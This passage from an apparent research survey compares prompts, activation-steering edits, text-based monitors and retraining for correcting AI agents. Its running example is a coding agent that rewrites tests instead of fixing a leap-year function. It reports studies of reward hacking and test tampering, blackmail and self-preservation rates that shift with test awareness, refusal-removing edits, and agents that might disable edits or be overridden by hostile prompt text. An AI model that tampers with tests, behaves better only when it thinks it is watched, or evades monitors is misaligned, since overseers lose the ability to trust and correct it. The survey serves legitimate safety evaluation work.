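| A-PSR (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In 2025, prompting steered models better than every other method tested, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. The usual steering vector, the difference of means, steered far worse than prompting. It was still among the best methods for detecting a concept, and ranked a passage containing the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. A linear probe detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, with an average score of 0.098.

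Edits did slightly better on the benchmark than its headline result suggests. LoReFT is an internal edit, because it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone, but Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning because it learns from examples by gradient descent. If LoReFT is counted as an edit, then a trained edit matched or beat the methods that change weights, although it did worse than prompting.

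A-PSR closed the gap by copying what a prompt does. *Steer Like the LLM* compares a model's activations on the same response with and without an instruction in front of it. The instruction changes some tokens' activations a lot and barely affects others, whereas a fixed vector pushes every token equally. The new method lets the strength depend on the token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z.$$

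Here $z$ is the direction, and training sets $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the edited activations come close to those the model has when given the instruction. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 at one token and $-1$ at the next, the edit adds $2\alpha z$ to the activation at the first token and leaves the second unchanged. A-PSR applies this kind of edit at every layer.

Its lead over prompting came from stronger expression of the concept, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request. Yang and colleagues measured this loss of relevance in a broader comparison of 23 methods. On the smaller model, a good prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.30, and A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. When the requests were in other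 languages, prompting kept all of its overall benefit, LoRA and A-PSR kept about 92%, and the difference of means kept 46%.

Other recent work has narrowed the gap between edits and fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench's evaluation of sparse autoencoders was unfair. When their own supervised procedure chose and labelled the features, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a steering method called a shift adapter, which scored 0.867 to LoRA's 0.914 across the 500 concepts. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Because that test used shorter answers and different requests, its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

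These results are only weak evidence about correcting an agent. According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained, and its requests were not designed to test particular concepts. The tests also involve adding something harmless, such as a mention of a bridge, which doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned. An instruction to leave a program's tests alone, however, conflicts with a habit that earned reward in training. Prompts and edits might both work less well against such a habit.

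### Instructions with details

An instruction can contain details that a single vector cannot. *Steer Like the LLM* also tested four models on requests for a particular format, using a program to check whether each answer complied. On average, the models complied in 61.6% of cases when an edit at one layer replaced the written instruction, and in 71.7% when they were given the instruction alone. Some of the instructions asked for a specific number of sections, and one direction for "several sections" cannot distinguish two from three. The operator of the leap-year agent may need to tell it that the client has changed the rule and that two particular tests should change, which a steering vector is unlikely to express.

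Combining the edit with an instruction in the prompt worked much better than either alone, raising average compliance to 87.9%. Coherence fell from 87.4 to 84.2 out of 100. The edit seems to make the model follow an instruction it has already read, which is easier than replacing the instruction.

### Skills stored as vectors

*Neural Procedural Memory* found a similar pattern in agents that carry out tasks. An agent attempts each training task 16 times while software records its activations. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the researchers contrast the activations from the successes with those from the failures. When the agent rarely succeeds, they contrast the steps in a failed attempt that made progress with those that repeated a command or caused an error. For a new task, the software retrieves the eight most similar training tasks and extracts one main direction from their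 contrasts. It adds a vector in this direction at three layers, using the greatest strength that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to normal.

The written alternative is a workflow, a step-by-step procedure drawn from past tasks and placed in the prompt. The table gives average scores out of 100 across four benchmarks, which cover household tasks, online shopping, school science experiments and a grid world.

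| Memory | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Fixed vector (better of two kinds) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
| Vector built for each task | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflow | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Vector and workflow | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The workflow beat the vector in every model. On the household tasks, combining them worked better than either alone. The success rates there are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, which would mean the combination solved 5 to 11 more tasks than the workflow alone. A gain of five tasks could be chance, but all three models improved. On the shopping tasks, MiniCPM3-4B did worse with the combination, scoring 51.2 compared with 55.0 for the workflow alone.

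In one example, the agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. With the workflow alone, it tried to pick up the second CD, failed because its hands were full, and then kept trying to put that CD in the safe even though it wasn't holding it. With the vector alone, it put the first CD in the safe and then went back for the second.

Using a vector took about as long as using written memory, with totals of 293 and 294 milliseconds including retrieval. The vector kept the prompt short, so the model read it in 71 milliseconds instead of 280, but retrieving, building and calibrating the vector took another 222 milliseconds. Written memory could be faster on later turns if the provider caches the text.

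### Written corrections during the task

A fixed instruction is the simplest kind of written correction. Alternatively, a second model can monitor the agent and write to it when something goes wrong. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained such a supervisor in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. They call it a steering agent, although it sends text and does not change activations. At each step, it first makes a yes-or-no judgement, which uses little compute, about whether guidance would matter. It reasons at length and writes a message only if the answer is likely to be yes.

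Shen and colleagues trained the supervisor by comparing runs in which the supervised agent continued from the same point in a task, several times with different messages and several times without one. The supervisor learned to intervene at points where messages changed the outcome most, and to write messages that improved the outcome.

The supervised agent searched for answers to questions, and each answer was scored by its overlap with the right one. With about one message per task from the supervisor, the agent's average score rose from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. The same supervisor without the training raised it by only 1.8 points. The same training added roughly 3.2 points when used on a planner that advises before the task and 2.2 points when used on a checker that reviews the result, so intervening partway through was more useful. With the most frequent messages, the gain reached 17.1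 points. Some of the improvement may come from the supervisor's knowledge rather than its corrections, because it was a stronger model than the agent.

Without more training, the supervisor also raised the scores of agents it had not been trained on, by 15.8 points for those built on Llama, 12.0 for Mistral and 5.9 for Phi-4. A steering vector can't be transferred between models this way, because its numbers are meaningful only in the network that produced them.

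Poor supervision can make agents perform worse. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the average score by 7.1 points, and the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained supervisor raised the average score by 5.3 points in the same setting.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* describes HiSentinel, a monitor that evaluates a coding agent's action before it takes effect. The monitor can allow the action, send it back with feedback, or pause until a person supplies missing information. It has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained by a larger model. The larger model was given the outcome of each recorded run, while HiSentinel was given only what had happened so far.

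| Coding agent | 50 repair tasks: alone | With monitor | 100 tasks with missing details: alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

For Qwen3-Coder on the repair tasks, the monitor turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained three tasks in each test, but these gains are much less certain. Of the monitor's 242 interventions with Qwen3-Coder, the researchers judged 109 helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. An earlier method that sent feedback every five steps made 284 interventions, of which three were helpful. It turned six successes into failures and one failure into a success.

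A monitor like this could stop the leap-year agent before it changes 366 to 365 in the file, and could return feedback instructing it to fix the function instead. An internal edit can make the bad action less likely, but cannot block that action once the agent has chosen it. The monitor also works with a model that the operator can access only through text, as the test with Claude shows.

An agent reads its instructions alongside everything else in the prompt, and hostile text there can override them. Edits partly avoid this problem: Herbster and colleagues showed that an edit can restore much of a model's honesty even when the system prompt tells the model to deceive. Instructions can also weaken over a conversation. In the 20-turn conversations described earlier, the system prompt lost about a fifth of its effect while the best edit lost none, although that edit made the text less fluent.

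### What retraining can do

An edit redirects abilities the agent already has, but training with a reward can add new ones. In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success on customer-service tasks for a shop from 45.6% to 67.5%. A model about thirty times larger, without this training, scored 64.0%. On a navigation benchmark, Qwen3-8B's success rose from 22.7% to 35.3%. No edit described so far has produced a gain as large as the one on the shop tasks without a person or a program supplying the answers.

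Reward has its own limit. In the algorithm Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, the agent attempts each task several times, and attempt $i$ counts in training according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, it gets a value of about $+2.65$ and each failure gets $-0.38$. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. On telephone-support tasks, success was 36.8% before training and 36.8% after it.

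Many of these failures began with one early mistake. In the telephone tasks, some tools are on the customer's phone, and the agent kept trying to use them itself instead of asking the customer. Chen and colleagues therefore correct failed attempts and train on the results, which in effect turns written corrections into a permanent change to the weights. When every attempt in a group fails, one copy of the model uses the scoring criteria to look for the decisive error, a second rewrites that step, and a third rejects rewrites that give away hidden information. A filter then removes rewritten steps that the agent would have been very unlikely to produce itself. The researchers report that this consistently beat ordinary reinforcement learning on five benchmarks.

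Retraining can also remove the cause of a fault that an edit only suppresses. When the Qwen Team corrected its reward, cheating almost disappeared and the share of tasks solved honestly rose by about 20 percentage points. In Wu and Tang's experiments, a reward penalty based on a "shortcut" direction reduced cheating much more than an edit along the same direction.

But new weights affect everything the agent does. *Steer Like the LLM* cites evidence that fine-tuning for a new task can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and Shen and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning fitted an agent too closely to its training environment. Retraining is also slow. After noticing that its models kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI took months to trace the habit to a reward used in training, and by then the next model was already learning it.

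### Edits during and after training

Edits can also help with retraining. A network in training can learn to cancel an edit that is always on. Anthropic used this effect in its 2025 research on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as flattery or making things up. Suppose fine-tuning on some dataset would raise a model's reading for flattery from 0 to 3. If the software adds 3 along that direction during training, the model already fits the flattering examples, so fitting them requires little change to its weights. When the software stops adding the vector after training, the reading falls back to about 0.

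Anthropic found that pushing a model towards an unwanted trait during training limited how much the model acquired that trait, and did less damage to general ability than steering against it afterwards. The method requires somebody to suspect the trait in advance, and nobody at OpenAI would have suspected one involving goblins.

An operator can also make a successful edit permanent. A constant vector can be folded exactly into the weights, as shown earlier, but A-PSR's edit cannot, because its strength depends on the token and is cut off at zero. For such an edit, the operator could run the edited agent, keep its good runs and fine-tune the unedited model on them, much as Chen and colleagues do with their rewritten steps. The operator could then no longer switch the correction off, but would not need special software to apply it.

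### Cost, access and inspection

| | Written instruction | Monitor that sends text | Internal edit | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A few sentences and some tests | 5,680 labelled actions for HiSentinel | 144 examples per concept in AxBench; recorded runs for agents | Tasks, a reward or good examples, and a training run |
| Extra running cost | A longer prompt | About 48% more tokens for Qwen3-Coder on the repair tasks | Small for a fixed vector, larger with probes or retrieval | None |
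| How to undo it | Delete the text | Switch it off | Switch it off | Reinstall the old weights |
| What a person can inspect | The whole instruction | Every message and decision | The direction and strength, but not directly their meaning | Mainly behaviour before and after |

Some edits need much less data than the table suggests. In the comparison of 23 methods, the difference of means kept a relatively large part of its effect with few examples, whereas A-PSR and LoRA needed more. The methods that work best therefore tend to lose some of the speed that makes edits attractive. The learned strength controller for robot arms is an extreme case, because it needs a reward and a simulator, and anyone who has both could retrain the robot instead.

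Switching off an instruction or an edit does not remove its past effects from the transcript or, for an edit, from the cache.

A person can read an instruction, but the agent may not follow it, as the agent with the missing CD shows. Vectors are harder to read. *Neural Procedural Memory* breaks its vectors down into 16 learned directions and uses a language model to name them. Three of the directions were never active, and others received names such as "premature task completion declaration". These names help people guess what a vector does, but the guesses still have to be tested.

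### Use in production

For one day in May 2024, Anthropic gave the public access to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a very high value. The model brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. This demonstrated what the feature did, but it didn't correct a fault in the model.

The laboratories' more recent system cards describe edits as a research tool. Anthropic steered its Mythos models to study what drives their destructive actions and how they behave when they are less aware of being graded. OpenAI's production probes read activations but do not edit them. No laboratory seems to have announced that it corrects a production agent with an internal edit. This is only weak evidence that none does, because companies don't have to disclose such edits and customers could not tell a constant edit from a small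 change to the weights.

### Choosing a correction

For the leap-year agent, instructions and a monitor are the natural place to start. They require no access to the network, they can distinguish a wrong test from an inconvenient one, and a monitor can catch the change before it does damage. They are also the only realistic choice for a customer who rents the model through a text interface.

An internal edit is worth trying when the operator runs the model, has recorded examples of the fault, and finds that the agent ignores instructions it has read. It is better for correcting a general tendency, such as overstepping a role, than for enforcing a rule with exceptions. An edit may also help where hostile text might override the prompt. Since edits and instructions often work better together, the operator should normally keep the instruction and test whether adding the edit improves the result.

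Retraining is the better choice when the fault is common, when the reward that caused it is still in use, or when the agent lacks the skill to do the job honestly. If the leap-year agent tampers with tests because it cannot repair the function, stopping the tampering is an immediate improvement because the failure is no longer hidden, but the function still gives the wrong number of days.

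## Evaluations of edited agents

An operator choosing between an instruction, an edit and retraining needs a test that evaluates all three in the same way. Several benchmarks now compare steering methods, but they mostly score single answers. Separate experiments have tested edits over many steps, but they use different controls, and there seems to be no standard benchmark for such tests yet.

### Benchmarks built for steering

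In SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues score each edit on the behaviour it targets and on the others. If the edit changes the score on dataset $d$ from $y_d$ to $y'_d$, they compute

$$\text{effectiveness} = \operatorname*{mean}_{d \in \text{target}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\operatorname*{mean}_{d \in \text{others}} (y'_d - y_d)^2}.$$

An edit that raises a score from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement measures how much an edit changes other behaviour, whether or not the change is harmful. If the same edit raises one unrelated score by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, entanglement is 0.1, the same as if both had fallen by 0.1.

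The edits with the largest effect removed refusals, which weakens a safeguard. The two best methods closed more than half the gap in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Edits against bias always closed less than 20% of the gap, and edits against false statements worked in only some models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, but Raj's milder edits lowered accuracy on school mathematics. The small change is therefore not good evidence that editing would preserve a coding agent's reasoning.

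Siu and colleagues also removed the filter that rejects edits with a large effect on ordinary requests. This made edits against refusals and false statements more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target cases recovered much of the loss. This failed for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used for calibration, so the edit was applied too often.

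*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each edit at one fixed strength, chosen on separate data, because an operator will rarely be able to recalibrate an edit for every kind of prompt. To pass, an edit must control the target behaviour reliably, preserve general ability, and keep working when the prompt changes. These changes include adding a role, using a different template, and encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

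The benchmark compares two steering methods on refusal in four models. All eight combinations raised accuracy, by 2 to 42 points, but failed the first gate, which requires a high final score, a clear improvement and stable results across questions. A combination with a large gain can therefore still fail if it started from a low score. The scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions, so the smallest gain may be a single question.

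The third gate is flawed because a combination can pass by starting with a low score. The gate divides the probability of the target answer after the prompt changes by the probability before. When the questions were encoded in Base64, all eight combinations scored between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. The models probably could not read the questions, with or without an edit. The only combination that passed, with a ratio of $0.48/0.58 \approx 0.83$, had the lowest score before the change. Another fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed with a ratio of 0.66.

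A fairer measure compares the edited model with an unedited one under the same change. Yang and colleagues make this comparison for other languages in SteerScope, the benchmark used to compare the 23 methods. They also vary each edit's strength and plot the target effect against the average of eleven side effects. Weak edits sometimes improved unrelated scores. Reversing the edit's direction removed or reversed these gains, so they probably came from related concepts rather than from small disturbances in general.

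SteerScope also has a useful control, a random vector computed as a difference of means after shuffling the labels on the examples. This vector has no intended meaning but still comes from the model's real activations, whereas a vector drawn uniformly at random mostly points in directions where activations hardly vary.

### Tests with more than one step

*SteeringSafety*, *FaithSteer-BENCH* and *SteerScope* do not follow an edit through a long task, which is where correcting an agent is hardest. The table compares them with the main experiments from earlier sections. "Artificial" means that the edit induces a behaviour nobody needs to correct.

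| Test | Kind of agent | Steps | Real or artificial fault | Controls | Side effects measured | Resistance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Game player | Whole mazes | Mostly artificial | Random channels, matching cheese positions | No | No |
| Sokoban plans | Game player | Whole levels | Mostly artificial, plus 200 failed levels | Random vectors | Whether the level is still solved | Recovery after the edit ends, in one study |
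| CTRL-STEER | Robot arm | Whole tasks | Artificial | No edit, fixed strengths | Task success | No |
| Roles in software teams | Team of language-model agents | Whole projects | Real | Prompt, retries, fine-tuning | Software quality | No |
| TACT with adjustable settings | Coding agent | 10 to over 200 turns | Real | No edit, fixed settings | Only through task success | No |
| Emotion vectors and blackmail | Email assistant | One short scenario | Both | Other emotions | Other misconduct | No |
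| Cheating direction on ImpossibleBench | Coding model | One task at a time | Real | No edit, two timings | Lost legitimate solutions | No |
| SAKIKO | Tool-choosing model | One decision | Real | Random and reversed vectors, wrong layer | Correct decisions spoiled | No |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Chat model | 20 turns | Artificial | No edit, prompt, standard vector | Fluency | No |
| Steering resistance | Chat model | One answer | Artificial | No edit, random features, copied text | No | Explicit restarts |
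| SteeringSafety | Chat model | One answer | Both | No edit | Other areas of safety, reasoning | No |
| FaithSteer-BENCH | Chat model | One multiple-choice answer | Artificial | No edit, changed prompts | General ability | No |
| SteerScope | Chat model | One answer | Artificial | Prompt, retraining, shuffled vector | Language, ability and safety | No |

It is often easier to show that an edit induces a fault than that it corrects one. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to 0%. Both effects are large, but the drop could not have exceeded 22 points. A real fault that occurs in 4% of runs can drop by at most 4 points, so testing its correction takes many more runs.

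*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) uses a design that an operator could extend to longer tasks. Its agents solve problems with a code-running tool that sometimes returns corrupted results. The researchers use 200 problems to compute a direction from the difference between activations after corrupted and correct results. They then test pushing activations both ways along it on 100 other problems, with up to four rounds of tool calls. The edit starts only after the first tool result. With the model GPT-OSS, 23 of the 100 runs never got a tool result, so they received no edit. If an edit corrected 20 of the other 77, it would succeed in 20% of all runs but 26% of the edited runs, and a report should give both rates.

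### Edits that hide a test from the model

Laboratories also steer models during evaluations to find out how the models behave when they do not recognise a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers found that features related to evaluations became more active later in training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how they steered the model along such features and along contrasts between fictional and real scenarios. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% with it.

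Anthropic repeated this with later models. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* reports that suppressing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful system prompts. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes a search of Claude Mythos Preview's activations for awareness that the model never put into words.

The model may previously have held back the extra misconduct because it recognised a test, but the edit may also have caused some of it by disturbing the model. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this with GLM-5, an open-weight model, in the blackmail scenario. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that a vector built from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector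 against test awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail. Steering towards "top shelf" often made the model say that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone.

Smith concludes that unrelated vectors are not neutral controls. But the shelf vector also changed how often the model mentioned a test, so it may have affected blackmail through test awareness, as the awareness vector was supposed to. Testing dozens of unrelated vectors instead of one would show how much blackmail varies under unrelated edits, and whether it varies with test awareness.

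Awareness of a test does not always make models behave better. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering models towards awareness made them carry out harmful hypothetical tasks more often. On tasks built from real data, the effect varied between models, and steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out.

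*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness of being tested in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model barely changed its self-preservation rate, but inducing that awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words that indicate awareness became only 4.4 points more common, so either most of the change happened without the model mentioning a test, or the steering vector affected something besides awareness.

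A model's alignment can also depend on whether it represents its grader as automated or human. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts to build a vector that contrasts an automated grader with a human one. Steering towards the automated grader made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly less misaligned in the blackmail scenario. This is directly relevant to the leap-year agent, because its training rewarded it for passing automated tests.

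All this makes it harder to test a correction. If the unedited agent recognises the test and behaves well, there is little tampering to correct, so the edit looks useless. If the edit makes the agent think about being tested, tampering may fall for that reason. The edit would still be running after release, but its effect could weaken in a real project that doesn't resemble a test. Conversely, an edit that lowers test awareness could appear to cause tampering that the agent had held back because it recognised the test.

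A second edit that suppresses test awareness only partly solves the problem of agents recognising tests, because nobody will deploy an agent with both edits and the two may interfere. Testing the agent with neither edit, each edit alone, and both together helps. Suppose the correction lowers tampering from 4% to 2% in the ordinary test, and from 10% to 5% with awareness suppressed. Halving tampering in both cases is encouraging. If tampering with awareness suppressed fell only from 10% to 9%, that would suggest the correction depends on the agent recognising a test.

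A more realistic test avoids the second edit. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic, and that removing metacognitive instructions from the system prompt eliminated this awareness even in capable models. AISI takes a similar approach in its sabotage tests, which simulate models helping with safety research inside AI companies.

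### A protocol for the agent that rewrites tests

To test an edit on the coding agent, an operator could compare these versions on the same tasks:

- the unedited agent, run twice
- the agent with an instruction not to weaken tests
- the agent retrained on the examples that supplied the steering vector
- the agent with the edit, with and without the instruction
- the agent with random vectors of the same length

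The second unedited run measures how much the agent's results vary without an edit. If the agent solves a task in 60% of attempts, it will fail 40% of the time when it repeats that task after a success. Without the second run, an edit that does nothing would seem to turn 40% of the agent's successes into failures. The study of software teams comes closest to making all of these comparisons.

Most tasks should be ordinary repairs. Others should have a test that is actually wrong, so that an edit that only stops the agent from touching test files loses points. Tasks with nothing to correct matter because an edit can do harm when it isn't needed. Herbster and colleagues' setting edit lowered general knowledge scores because neutral text fell on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary, so the edit changed activations that were already fine. The operator should also include very hard tasks,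 where an honest agent may have to report failure, and impossible ones such as those in ImpossibleBench.

If the unedited agent tampers in 4% of runs, 1,000 runs contain about 40 cases. If the edit halves that number, the drop is about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. In 100 runs, the same effect would be a drop from about four cases to two, which could easily be chance. Testing every edit strength with 1,000 runs each would be wasteful, so the operator can measure the dose-response curve at five or more strengths on a smaller set of tasks where tampering is common, then fix one strength for the main test, as Ding and colleagues do.

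Replaying recorded sessions provides more test cases than full runs and takes fewer resources. Anthropic replayed sessions to study destructive actions, and Li and colleagues did so to test written corrections. If an edit would normally be active from the start of a session, the software must recompute the cache with the edit on. Full runs are still necessary because the agent's earlier words in the recording were produced without the edit.

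Replayed sessions also make random vectors affordable. If $k$ of $n$ random vectors do at least as well as the real one, Li and Li calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + n}.$$

Their 59 random vectors could give a p-value as low as $1/60 \approx 0.017$, and 19 would be enough to reach 0.05. They also reversed the vector and applied it at the wrong layer. Given the GLM-5 result, an operator should add control vectors built from shuffled labels and from unrelated sentences.

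The operator needs a second set of tests, which the agent never sees, to catch other ways of cheating. A solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is suspicious, however the agent produced it. A reviewer who does not know which version of the agent made the changes should then check for deleted tests, special cases in the source file and solutions copied from elsewhere. Suppose the unedited agent rewrote the test in 40 runs, and in those runs the edited agent repairs the function in 18, reports failure in 10, still rewrites the test in 7 and cheats in another way in 5. Rewritten tests have fallen by 83%, but cheating overall has fallen by 70%, and the edited agent repairs the function in fewer than half of the runs. The ImpossibleBench thesis counted legitimate solutions as well as cheats, while Li and Li tracked what each changed decision became, but only for a single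 choice of action.

In some sessions, the operator should switch the edit off halfway through, then keep the altered cache in half of these sessions and recompute it from the text in the other half. If tampering returns sooner in the sessions with a recomputed cache, the altered cache was prolonging the edit's effect. If the tampering rate rises above the unedited agent's, lifting the edit has made the agent worse. Taufeeque and colleagues observed what happened in Sokoban after an edit ended, but none of the coding-agent experiments in the table includes a period after the edit ends. Luan and colleagues' sessions of up to 200 turns would be long enough to include one.

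These experiments also do not test whether an agent would disable an edit if it could. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* calls for better experiments on resistance in larger models. To test this, the operator could add a file that controls the edit and record whether the agent changes it.

The operator should decide before the main test how many spoiled tasks are acceptable and how many cases the test needs. Li and Li did this, and they dropped one model, Qwen3.5-9B, before trying any edit because they required 30 correct decisions of a certain kind and it had made only 29.
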